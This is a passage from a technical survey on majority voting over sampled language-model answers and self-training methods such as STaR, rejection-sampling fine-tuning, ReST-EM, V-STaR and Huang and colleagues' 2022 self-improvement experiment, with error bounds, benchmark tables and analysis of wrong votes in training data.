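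The success rate of single samples therefore does not determine how often the vote succeeds. If all the wrong samples on question A gave the same answer, that answer would have a probability of 0.60 and the vote would usually fail, although single samples would be right as often as before. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) makes the same point about published test results, from which researchers generally need to know which responses agree, as well as which are correct, to work out the accuracy of a vote.

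### A bound on the error

If the correct answer is the most probable one, the chance of a wrong vote has a simple upper limit. Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, state it as

P(wrong vote) ≤ (K − 1) exp(−GΔ²/2)

where K is the number of possible answers, G is the number of independent samples and Δ is the correct answer's lead in probability over its closest rival. The proof has three steps:

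1. Pick one wrong answer. Score each sample +1 if it gives the correct answer, −1 if it gives the chosen wrong one and 0 otherwise. The expected score is at least Δ.
2. The wrong answer can tie with or beat the correct one only if the average score is zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent values, limits the chance of this to exp(−GΔ²/2).
3. There are K − 1 wrong answers, so add up their limits.

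With four possible answers and 32 samples, a lead of 0.5 gives a limit of 3 × exp(−4), or about 5%. A lead of 0.1 gives 2.56, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The bound is also loose. For Question A, which has a lead of 0.20, the formula requires 205 samples to guarantee an error below 5%, but the actual error is already under 0.1% with 200. The exponent is still useful because it shows that halving the lead quadruples the number of samples needed for the same guarantee. Vakada and colleagues checked the general trend on 64 problems from MATH-500, where the vote became more accurate as they drew more samples.

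The formula does not apply when a wrong answer is the most probable one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this case for questions with two possible answers. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.3, their result implies that a vote over 33 samples is wrong at least 93% of the time. They distinguish these systematic errors from errors due to chance in the sampling. More samples remove the chance errors, but the systematic ones generally cannot be identified without outside information.

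### Vote share as a measure of confidence

Wang, Wei and colleagues found that vote share on GSM8K was highly correlated with accuracy and proposed using a low share as a sign that the model is unsure. Liang, Song and colleagues went further in *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (2024), with a hypothesis they called "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness". Research on harder questions has since found many exceptions.

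Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Fifty-three members of a graduate computer science course had collected them, drawing 50 samples per question from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. The rank correlation between vote share and whether the majority answer was correct was positive in every comparison, but it was only 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. Agreement is probably a weaker sign of correctness on GPQA because samples can easily coincide when there are only four options, whereas AIME answers range from 0 to 999.

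These are some of the GPQA results:

| Model | Average vote share | Questions with a vote share of at least 80% | Wrong majority among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 77% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with chain of thought | 79% | 59% | 28% |

The largest model's answers were the most consistent but no more accurate than the mini version's. A rule that accepted any answer with 80% agreement would have accepted almost as many wrong answers as right ones from the largest model. The last row has the lowest error rate and is the closest to the 2022 method, because its prompts asked for written reasoning. Althoubi notes that in another of Ding's tests, shuffling the answer options reduced the vote's accuracy from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement came from a bias toward certain positions in the list.

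Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, looked at what voting does to each question. He drew 64 samples per GPQA Diamond question from two small models:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote over 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Accuracy of the vote where agreement was highest | 52.5% | 28.6% |

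Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average. This is possible because a question can gain more from voting than it can lose. When a wrong answer leads, the correct one has a probability below 50%, so voting lowers accuracy by less than 50 points. With four options, a correct answer can lead with slightly more than 25%, so voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points. For Qwen, the largest loss was 47 points and the largest gain was at least 66. The count of harmed questions also includes tiny losses, such as a fall from 2% to 0%.

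Bahuguna then tried using agreement among samples to decide when to take a full vote. If at least 75% of the first eight samples agreed, he accepted their answer. Otherwise, he took a vote over 64. With this method Qwen scored 36.8%, almost the same as when always voting over 64, using 40 samples on average. The method saved computation but did not identify the questions that voting harms.

### Wrong answers that agree

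Models repeat some mistakes in every sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong greedy answer that all 15 further samples repeat in meaning. On science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between samples could expose the errors. They used AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen correct answer better than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. A method based on the entropy of the sampled answers scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This failure mostly follows from the definition of self-consistent errors, since the method relies on disagreement and these errors show none.

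A second model may help catch errors that one model makes consistently. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But different models' errors are not fully independent. In an exploratory comparison, Ding found that GPT models and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

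Zhang and colleagues tested whether independent votes could produce the agreement seen on wrong answers. They estimated how often a model gives each answer to a question, then simulated independent votes with those probabilities. For five open models, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement in runs where the majority was wrong. Much like the model in question B, these models had a stable preference for a wrong answer. For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. Differences between the students' runs could explain the rest.

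Reasoning can make these preferences stronger. Althoubi used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a written chain of thought, so he could compare the two modes without changing the model's parameters. His measure is the chance that two different wrong samples for the same question give the same answer:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ is the number that give the wrong answer a. In the earlier example of 16 samples with a gold answer of 15, eleven are wrong, and seven of those give 12. The other four each give a different answer, so C is 42/110, or 0.38. On MATH-500, the smaller Qwen3 model's average C rose from 0.38 without reasoning to 0.51 with it. C rose in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five sets of questions.

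Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct, from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out in the overall benefit from voting. Vote share still predicted correctness well on these tests. With reasoning, its AUROC was 0.92 for the smaller model and 0.94 for the larger on MATH-500, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the other four sets. All four figures were slightly higher without reasoning.

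These figures look much better than Ding's, partly because the questions and models differ. Multiple-choice tests also limit how well any measure of confidence can do, because a lucky guess counts as a correct answer. In Althoubi's example, Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of GPQA questions correctly. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest at random among four options, it knew only 18% of the answers, and more than half of its correct answers were lucky. Its vote share had an AUROC of 0.61, but under these assumptions even a perfect measure could reach only about 0.74.

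Althoubi also tried to improve the vote by weighting samples by other signs of confidence, including token probabilities and response length. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and dataset did significantly better than counting each sample once. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

A vote over 40 samples takes about 40 times as much computation as a single answer, and the model has to repeat the process for every new question. In their conclusion, Wang, Wei and colleagues suggested avoiding this by using self-consistency to produce better training data, then fine-tuning the model on it so that it answers more accurately in a single attempt.

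## Learning from one's own correct reasoning: STaR and its successors

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) also trains a model on its own rationales, but it selects them using gold answers instead of votes. It therefore combines self-training on rationales with supervision from answer labels.

### The STaR loop

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. Each round of their method has four steps:

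1. Generate: the model sees a few worked examples, then writes one rationale and answer for each question, using greedy decoding.
2. Filter: keep the rationale if its final answer matches the gold answer.
3. Retry: for each question the model got wrong, add the gold answer to the prompt as a hint and ask for a new rationale. Keep it if it ends in the right answer.
4. Fine-tune: train the original GPT-J on everything kept, with the hints removed from the prompts.

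The fine-tuned model then writes the rationales for the next round, and the process repeats until accuracy stops improving. Each round of training restarts from the original model to avoid overfitting, so one round affects the next only through the rationales it produces.

STaR calls its third step "rationalization". Given the correct answer as a hint, the model can work backwards to a rationale. The hint is removed before training so that the model learns to write the rationale unaided. Without this step, the model trains only on questions it can already answer, and it stops improving when a round solves no new ones.

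### Results with and without hints

The researchers tested STaR on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, and on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K:

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J with worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-J fine-tuned to answer without a rationale | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

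A GPT-3 model about 30 times larger, fine-tuned to answer directly, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA. The STaR figures are the best the researchers saw before accuracy levelled off, so they may be slightly optimistic.

Hints raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 3.7 points, and by 9.0 points (from 60.9% to 69.9%) when the fine-tuning data left out the worked examples. They made little difference on GSM8K, perhaps because they produced usable rationales for only 0.5% of the training questions. Progress on GSM8K was also slow, taking 36 rounds without hints and another ten with them.

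Hints helped most in a third task, adding two numbers digit by digit. GPT-J initially got less than 1% of two-digit sums right, but one round with hints raised this to 32%. Without hints, the model generally did badly on sums of one length until it had mastered sums one digit shorter. After 16 rounds, STaR reached 89.5% accuracy on sums of up to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without the written steps.

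The starting model needs some ability to reason. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get started even on addition.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The filter checks only the final answer, so it also keeps faulty rationales that happen to end correctly. In one of Zelikman and colleagues' examples, a squirrel has run up to its home, and the question is where a small dog is likely to be barking. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs, then gave the correct answer, "tree", without any reasoning that supports it.

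Faulty rationales pass the filter more often when a question has fewer possible answers. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of questions and guesses at random on the rest. With five options, it guesses correctly on another 12%, so 23% of the rationales that pass are faulty. With two options, the figure is 43%. It is close to zero if the answer could be any number, although a mistaken calculation can still give the right result. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledged that yes-or-no questions would produce many poor rationales.

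A hint makes it even easier for a faulty rationale to pass. In some experiments, the training examples included hints, and the model learned that the hinted answer was always right. One question asked where a man might have been waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The rationale argued for the airport, then gave the hinted answer, "train station".

The researchers found that sampling at a higher temperature instead of using hints produced more correct answers with incorrect reasoning and consistently worse models. In *Beyond Human Data*, however, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) reported that in their early experiments with larger models, hints substantially increased the number of faulty rationales that passed, so they relied on sampling. The difference may come from the models' ability. Extra correct answers from a weak model are often lucky guesses, whereas a stronger model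 is more likely to find a real solution.

STaR still seems to have improved the reasoning overall. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 people to rank rationales for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training. The participants were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's rationale above the original one. But *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) recommends feedback on individual steps where the reasoning itself matters, as in education.

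### Filtered fine-tuning as a policy gradient

STaR looks like ordinary fine-tuning, but its filter acts as a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let y be a complete response, with its rationale and answer, and let p(y) be the probability that the model gives it. The chance of a correct answer is

J = Σ p(y) · 1[y is correct]

where 1[y is correct] equals 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Training changes p(y) but not whether a response is correct, so the gradient is

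∇J = Σ 1[y is correct] ∇p(y) = Σ p(y) · 1[y is correct] ∇ log p(y)

The last step uses the identity ∇p = p ∇ log p. The result is an average over the model's own samples, so we can sample some responses, discard the wrong ones and take one training step that makes the others more likely. On average, this step follows the gradient of expected correctness. In reinforcement learning, this gradient is called a policy gradient, where the "policy" is the model that chooses the outputs.

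The earlier calculation for translation had the same form but kept every sample, so the average update was zero. Here, the direction of the average update comes entirely from filtering the samples.

Suppose a model has only three possible responses to a question, each with its own logit. The table compares a single step with training until the model reproduces the kept samples exactly:

| Response | Initial probability | Average push on its logit in one step | Probability after a complete fit |
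|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.30 | +0.18 | 0.75 |
| B (correct) | 0.10 | +0.06 | 0.25 |
| C (wrong) | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0 |

Response C loses probability even though it never appears in the training data, because the probabilities must sum to 1. A gets three times the push that B gets because A appears three times as often among the samples. The first step therefore favours the correct response that was already more likely.

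If the filter keeps each correct response with probability a and each wrong one with probability b, the average step is (a − b)∇J. Errors therefore shorten the step without changing its direction, as long as the filter accepts correct responses at a higher rate than wrong ones. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) proves that, for a single question, fine-tuning on samples weighted by an exponential function of their reward also follows the direction of the policy gradient.

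### Where practice departs from the derivation

The exact equivalence has several requirements:

- The samples come from the current model, drawn according to its own probabilities.
- The model takes only one step before drawing new samples.
- Every correct sample counts equally, and the average includes the discarded samples as zeros.

STaR meets none of these conditions fully. It uses greedy decoding, which gives one response per question instead of a random sample, and it generates hinted rationales from a different prompt. It also trains for many steps on the same data, starting from the original parameters rather than those that produced the samples. Zelikman and colleagues therefore described STaR as an approximation to a policy gradient.

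With many steps, the model instead moves towards the distribution of the rewarded samples (last column of the table), as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*. They proved that this can be faster than a policy gradient in a simplified problem, where a learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of options. If the best of three options starts with a probability of 1%, the policy gradient can take on the order of 10,000 steps to move away from the worse ones, compared with a few hundred for the other method, ignoring constant factors. The proof assumes that every option earns some reward, so it does not directly cover rewards of 0 and 1.

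Averaging over only the correct samples also changes the objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, with enough samples, this gives the gradient of log J instead of J. Since ∇ log J = ∇J / J, a question the model answers correctly 10% of the time gets ten times its usual weight, while one it answers correctly 80% of the time gets 1.25 times. Keeping one random correct rationale per question has a similar effect.

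*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that keeping all the correct samples favours easy questions. With 32 samples per question, a question with an 80% success rate contributes about 26 rationales, while one with a 5% success rate contributes fewer than two. Singh and colleagues reduced this imbalance by keeping at most ten solutions per question.

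### From expert iteration to V-STaR

STaR was inspired by expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. A slow search through possible moves acts as the expert, and a neural network learns to imitate its choices. The improved network then guides the next search. For language models, sampling many responses and keeping the best ones can replace the search. Havrilla and colleagues (2024) drew 96 samples per question in this way in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*. *Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that the method did as well as or better than PPO, a more complex reinforcement learning algorithm.

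Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses a single round. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, first trained LLaMA models on the human-written solutions in GSM8K. Each model then produced 100 solutions per training question. The researchers removed those with a wrong answer or a faulty calculation and kept one for each distinct list of equations. They then trained the pretrained model again on the human-written and generated solutions together:

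| Model | Human-written solutions only | With the model's own solutions added | Distinct solutions per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 5.25 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 5.26 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 2.78 |

The largest model gained nothing, although almost 89 of its 100 solutions per question were correct. It had overfitted the training questions and kept producing similar solutions, and as with the parsers, correct labels helped little when they contained nothing new. Pooling the solutions of five models raised the largest model's accuracy to 57.9%, and a similar pool from four models raised the smallest model's to 49.3%.

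Singh and colleagues returned to training over several rounds with ReST-EM. Each round samples solutions, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes the original model on them, without hints or human-written solutions in the training data. "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, an established method for fitting models with unobserved parts, here the rationale. In theory, if each round fits the correct responses perfectly, the model cannot become less likely to answer the training questions correctly, but this guarantee does not extend to new questions.

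In the experiments, the larger of two PaLM 2 models gained 6.3 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, but most of the improvement came in the first round. Its accuracy was 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. On APPS, a set of programming tasks with about a third as many training problems, accuracy on new problems fell in the second round while accuracy on the training problems kept rising, and the researchers suspected overfitting.

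More rounds can still be better than more samples. When Singh and colleagues used three times as many MATH samples in a single round, accuracy reached only 40.3%. They also found that restarting from the original model worked about as well as continuing from the latest one on APPS, but much better on HumanEval, a programming test they had not used for training.

All these methods discard the wrong solutions. In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used them to train a verifier, a second model that learns to prefer correct solutions to wrong ones. At test time, the first model writes 64 solutions and the verifier chooses one. With LLaMA 2 models, this improved accuracy over earlier self-improvement and verification methods by 6 to 17 points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming. Some of these comparisons favoured V-STaR, because the STaR-style models gave only one answer. V-STaR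 also beat a majority vote over the same number of solutions.

Most of V-STaR's improvement between rounds came from the verifier rather than the model that generated solutions. A fourth round on programming tasks added only 0.3%. Using the verifier to choose among correct solutions during training also helped little.

### The shift to reinforcement learning in 2025

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards took over much of this role in 2025. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) write in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that earlier work on mathematical reasoning mainly built synthetic datasets and fine-tuned models on them, but many open projects adopted reinforcement learning after the success of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. These reinforcement learning methods also rely on gold answers, but they draw new samples throughout training, update the current model instead of restarting,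 and usually learn from wrong responses as well.

Filtered fine-tuning gives correct responses a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, whereas the group-relative method GRPO gives wrong ones a negative weight. Subtracting a constant from every reward mainly makes policy-gradient steps less noisy. It does not change their average direction, because the constant's contribution averages to zero over unfiltered samples.

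Xiong and colleagues compared several methods that use new samples in each round. The figures are average accuracies over three sets of mathematics problems:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Correct responses only | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| Correct responses only, adjusted for changes since sampling | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Basic policy gradient, with wrong responses | 53.9% | 24.2% |
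| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

The adjusted version reweights each token by how much its probability has changed since the model wrote it, and limits the effect of large changes. It came within a point of GRPO on both models, so most of the improvement did not require training on wrong responses. Qwen's scores may partly reflect recall of MATH-500, one of the three test sets, but the gap was similarly small for Llama.

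Training on correct responses alone improved the model faster than GRPO at first, but it quickly reduced the entropy of the model's outputs, leaving less variety among later samples, and GRPO eventually overtook it. GRPO's advantage over the basic policy gradient came mostly from skipping questions with no correct responses. Xiong and colleagues found that training on those questions could seriously harm the model.

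Wrong responses also make training harder to control. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that training only on correct samples is stable because the objective, the log-probability of those samples, cannot rise above zero. Log-probability has no lower limit, so repeatedly training against the same wrong responses can ruin a model. This helps explain why reinforcement learning relies on fresh samples and limits on each update.

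Filtered fine-tuning is still used alongside reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers may apply it at several stages of training, even after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *CUA-Master* (2026) trains models to operate computers. It fine-tunes on verified examples over several rounds, restarting from the same base model each time, as STaR does, and finishes with reinforcement learning.

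### The role of the gold answer

In the earlier example, where the majority answer was wrong, STaR's filter would discard all seven responses that gave that answer, however confident the model was. If no response is correct, the question adds no training data unless a hint produces a usable rationale. The model may stop improving, but training doesn't directly reinforce a wrong answer.

The filter checks only the final answer against the gold answer, so a faulty rationale that reaches the right answer can pass, become more common in the next round and pass again. Gold answers limit this problem only if the same reasoning leads to wrong answers on other questions.

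The filter also requires a gold answer for every training question. Zelikman and colleagues suggested that the majority answer might replace it, which would let STaR learn from questions alone.

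## Fine-tuning on majority-voted reasoning: the 2022 experiment

In October 2022, Huang, Gu and colleagues at Google and the University of Illinois replaced the gold answer in this kind of training with a majority vote. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, they sampled many rationales for each question from PaLM-540B, kept those that ended in the majority answer and fine-tuned the model on them. The self-consistency experiments earlier that year had also used PaLM-540B, among other models.

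### From votes to training examples

The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample: place a few worked examples with human-written rationales in the prompt, then sample 32 rationales for each training question at temperature 0.7.
2. Vote: use the most frequent final answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Filter: keep every rationale that ends in this answer and drop the rest.
4. Fine-tune: write each kept rationale in four formats and train the model for 10,000 steps, with 32 examples per step.

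One of the paper's examples is about a restaurant bill. A family orders a $10 appetizer and four main courses at $20 each, then adds a 20% tip, and the problem is to find the total. The paper shows three of the model's responses:

| Calculation | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 20 = 80; 10 + 80 = 90; 90 × 1.2 = 108 | $108 | Kept |
| 4 × 20 = 80; 20% of 80 = 16; 80 + 16 = 96 | $96 | Dropped |
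| 4 × 20 = 80; 20% of 90 = 18; 90 + 18 = 108 | $108 | Kept |

The dropped response leaves out the appetizer. The other two add the tip in different ways, and the model trains on both. But the filter doesn't check whether $108 is correct. If two of the three responses had left out the appetizer, it would have kept those two and dropped the correct one.

The four formats differ in whether the prompt contains worked examples and whether the model must write the full rationale or only the answer. If the prompt has no examples but asks for a rationale, it ends with "Let's think step by step." Huang and colleagues mixed the formats to keep the model from overfitting to one kind of prompt or answer.

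GSM8K has 7,473 training questions, according to *Natural Language Fine-Tuning* (2024), so the model generated about 239,000 rationales for that task. Unanimous votes on every question would have produced about 957,000 training examples. The 10,000 fine-tuning steps used only 320,000 examples, or about 43 per question. Fine-tuning therefore covered less than one full pass through the data, unless the average vote share was below a third.

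### Results on six tasks

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each of six tasks. Besides GSM8K, they used DROP, which asks questions about a passage that often require counting or arithmetic. ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA are multiple-choice tests, mostly of elementary science. ANLI-A2 and ANLI-A3 ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning, on questions outside the training sets:

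| Task | Answer without a rationale | Answer with one rationale | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 17.9% → 32.2% | 56.5% → 73.5% | 74.4% → 82.1% |
| DROP | 60.0% → 71.7% | 70.6% → 76.2% | 78.2% → 83.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 87.1% → 87.2% | 85.2% → 88.3% | 88.7% → 89.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 84.4% → 92.0% | 86.4% → 93.0% | 90.0% → 94.4% |
| ANLI-A2 | 55.8% → 64.8% | 58.9% → 65.3% | 64.5% → 66.5% |
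| ANLI-A3 | 55.8% → 66.9% | 60.6% → 67.3% | 63.4% → 67.9% |

All 18 figures rose after fine-tuning. With a single rationale, the fine-tuned model beat the original model's majority vote on OpenBookQA and both ANLI sets, and came within a percentage point of it on GSM8K. One response from the fine-tuned model therefore gave most of the benefit that had previously required voting over dozens.

The voted results set records on four of the tasks, though these have long been surpassed. On GSM8K, the previous best was 82.3%, from a method that combined 100 responses using a verifier.

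### Why a better vote matters

Higher accuracy with one rationale could mean only that the model had learned to reproduce its own majority votes. In the two invented questions used to explain self-consistency, the correct answer leads on question A and a wrong one leads on question B. A model that copied its votes perfectly would always get A right and B wrong. Its average accuracy with one rationale would rise from 38% to 50%, but its accuracy with a vote over many rationales would stay at 50%.

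After fine-tuning, majority-vote accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.4% to 82.1%, a net gain of about 100 of the 1,319 test questions. The most common answer must have changed from wrong to correct on at least that many questions. Copying the earlier majority answers could have raised single-answer accuracy from 56.5% to about 74.4%, but it would have left majority-vote accuracy near 74.4%.

Two other explanations can account for only a small part of this gain:

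- Sharpening makes a vote over 32 samples more likely to find the model's most probable answer. But the original model's accuracy hardly improved beyond 15 samples, so its votes were probably already close to that limit.
- The researchers chose the sampling temperature for the fine-tuned model by comparing four values on the test questions. However, accuracy on GSM8K was roughly 80% or more at all four.

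The most likely explanation is that training on one question also helps with others. If most of the kept rationales about bills include every item, the model may stop omitting an item on a new question, even if that was its most common mistake there. Wei and colleagues' theorem describes a similar process for images, where correct labels on neighbouring images outweigh a wrong one.

The fine-tuned model also needed fewer votes. With five samples, it was already more accurate than the original model with 32.

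### Tasks outside the training data

To see whether the improvement carried over to other tasks, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on questions from all six tasks and tested it on six others. These are the results with one rationale per question:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AQUA (algebra problems) | 35.8% | 39.0% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 79.0% | 82.8% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 75.3% | 77.8% |
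| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 79.1% | 80.1% |
| ANLI-A1 (same format as A2 and A3) | 68.8% | 79.2% |
| MNLI, first test set (similar to ANLI) | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| MNLI, second test set | 74.0% | 82.2% |

Huang and colleagues concluded that the model's overall reasoning had improved. The largest gains, of 8 to 10 points, came on ANLI-A1 and MNLI, which closely resemble two of the training tasks. On AQUA, StrategyQA and RTE, which the researchers considered significantly different from the training data, the gains were only 1.0 to 3.2 points. Some of the improvement transferred to unfamiliar tasks, but much of it was probably specific to the kinds of question the model was trained on.

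### Rationales, questions and prompts

The researchers also trained versions of the model on only some of the four formats. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in the conference version of the paper, added the third row of this table for GSM8K:

| Training examples | Answer without a rationale | Answer with one rationale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 56.5% |
| Answers only | 23.6% | 61.6% |
| Rationales only, always after worked examples | 29.2% | 69.4% |
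| All four formats | 32.2% | 73.5% |

Fine-tuning on the majority answers alone raised accuracy with one rationale by 5.1 points, compared with 17.0 for the full mixture. Rationales show the model how to reach an answer, and they also make the data more varied. Without them, all the responses kept for one question reduce to the same short text, such as "The answer is 9." Each question then provides at most two different training examples, one with worked examples in the prompt and one without, compared with up to 66 when rationales are included.

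The model could also write its own training questions. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues used only ten real questions from GSM8K. They prompted the model with several of these in random order, and it generated new ones. They kept the new questions on which the vote was highly confident and fine-tuned the model on them. Accuracy with one rationale rose to 66.2%, and voted accuracy rose to 78.1%. These gains were about half of those from fine-tuning on the real training questions.

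Another experiment replaced the human-written rationales in the prompt with ones the model wrote. The model first answered questions after the phrase "Let's think step by step", and its responses became the worked examples for other questions. A vote over 40 samples, using 20 different prompts with four of these examples each, scored 74.2% on GSM8K. The score was 74.4% with eight human-written examples and 70.1% with the phrase alone.

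The examples probably contained many mistakes, since the model answered only 43.0% of questions correctly when it used this phrase with greedy decoding. Huang and colleagues suggested that the variety of the prompts made up for this. The experiment tested only prompting, not fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that the whole procedure works without the human-written rationales used in all the main results.

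### Smaller models

The rationales from PaLM-540B were also useful for training smaller models. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller versions of PaLM on them and tested accuracy on GSM8K with one rationale:

| Model | Before | After training on the 540B model's rationales |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM-8B | 5.0% | 33.4% |
| PaLM-62B | 29.7% | 57.4% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 73.5% |

After fine-tuning, each of the smaller models outperformed the next larger model without fine-tuning. Each gained about 28 points, more than the 17 points PaLM-540B gained from its own rationales. The smaller models were learning from a larger one, which is called distillation, and its rationales contained solutions they could seldom have found themselves.

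Self-training worked much less well on a smaller model. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues applied their method to UL2, an open model with 20 billion parameters, using 40 samples per question. Changes in majority-vote accuracy ranged from −0.2 to +1.5 points across the six tasks. The largest gain was on GSM8K, from 6.4% to 7.9%, or about 20 more correct answers. When a program corrected calculation errors in the responses, that gain shrank to 0.3 points.

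UL2's majority votes on the GSM8K training questions were probably wrong more than 90% of the time, yet training on them did not reduce its accuracy. On the two ANLI sets, its votes were initially about 37% accurate, hardly better than guessing among three options.

According to the conference version, larger models should benefit more because they learn better from worked examples in a prompt and their confidence tends to be better calibrated. The comparison with UL2 can't isolate these two causes, because UL2 also has a different architecture and started from a much lower accuracy.

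Later results with small models are similar. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models with one to two billion parameters on majority-voted responses. Accuracy changed by −1.3 to +2.5 points across nine comparisons. However, they trained on only one response per question, which may also have limited the gains.

### Wrong votes in the training data

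Huang and colleagues set no minimum vote share for questions from the training sets. If the majority answer won only five votes out of 32, the model still trained on the five rationales that led to it. They applied a confidence filter only to questions the model had written itself.

Huang and colleagues relied instead on calibration. On the GSM8K training questions, they compared each majority answer's vote share with how often answers with that share were correct, and found that vote share was well calibrated. Wrong majority answers therefore tended to have fewer rationales supporting them. In the conference version, they describe this as the basis of the method.

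The probabilities that a model assigns to its own responses would have been a worse guide. In their voting experiments, Wang and colleagues had found that weights based on these probabilities were nearly equal, and concluded that the probabilities did not distinguish well between correct and incorrect solutions.

Even a perfectly calibrated vote leaves wrong labels in the data. PaLM-540B's majority vote was correct on 74.4% of GSM8K test questions, so if the training questions were about as difficult, roughly a quarter of the pseudo-labels were wrong.

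Keeping all the agreeing rationales reduces the influence of these errors, because questions with a high vote share contribute more rationales. Suppose the vote share is 90% on half the questions and 30% on the other half, and that each share equals the probability that the majority answer is right. Then 60% of the majority answers are right. But the questions with a 90% share contribute three times as many rationales as the others, so 75% of the kept rationales end in a right answer. Requiring a vote share of at least 50% would raise this figure to 90%, but would discard the harder half of the questions.

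This weighting helps only if wrong answers get fewer votes. It would have done little for the largest GPT-4.1 model on graduate-level science questions, where almost half of the majority answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong.

Errors in the voted answers can reduce the gains from fine-tuning. In *ReGenesis*, Peng, Xia and colleagues (2024) applied Huang and colleagues' method to Mistral-7B on five tasks. Majority-vote accuracy rose by an average of 1.0 point when votes selected the training rationales and by 6.3 points when gold answers did.

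### A higher temperature after training

Fine-tuning changed the best temperature for voting. Huang and colleagues sampled from the original PaLM-540B at 0.7, following earlier work. They then tried 0.7, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 with the fine-tuned model on GSM8K and DROP, and 1.2 worked best on both. They believed training had reduced the entropy of the model's outputs. A lower-entropy model needs a higher temperature to produce the varied samples that voting depends on. This is early evidence that training on votes reduces entropy, but it is indirect because it comes from the best temperature, not from measuring entropy.

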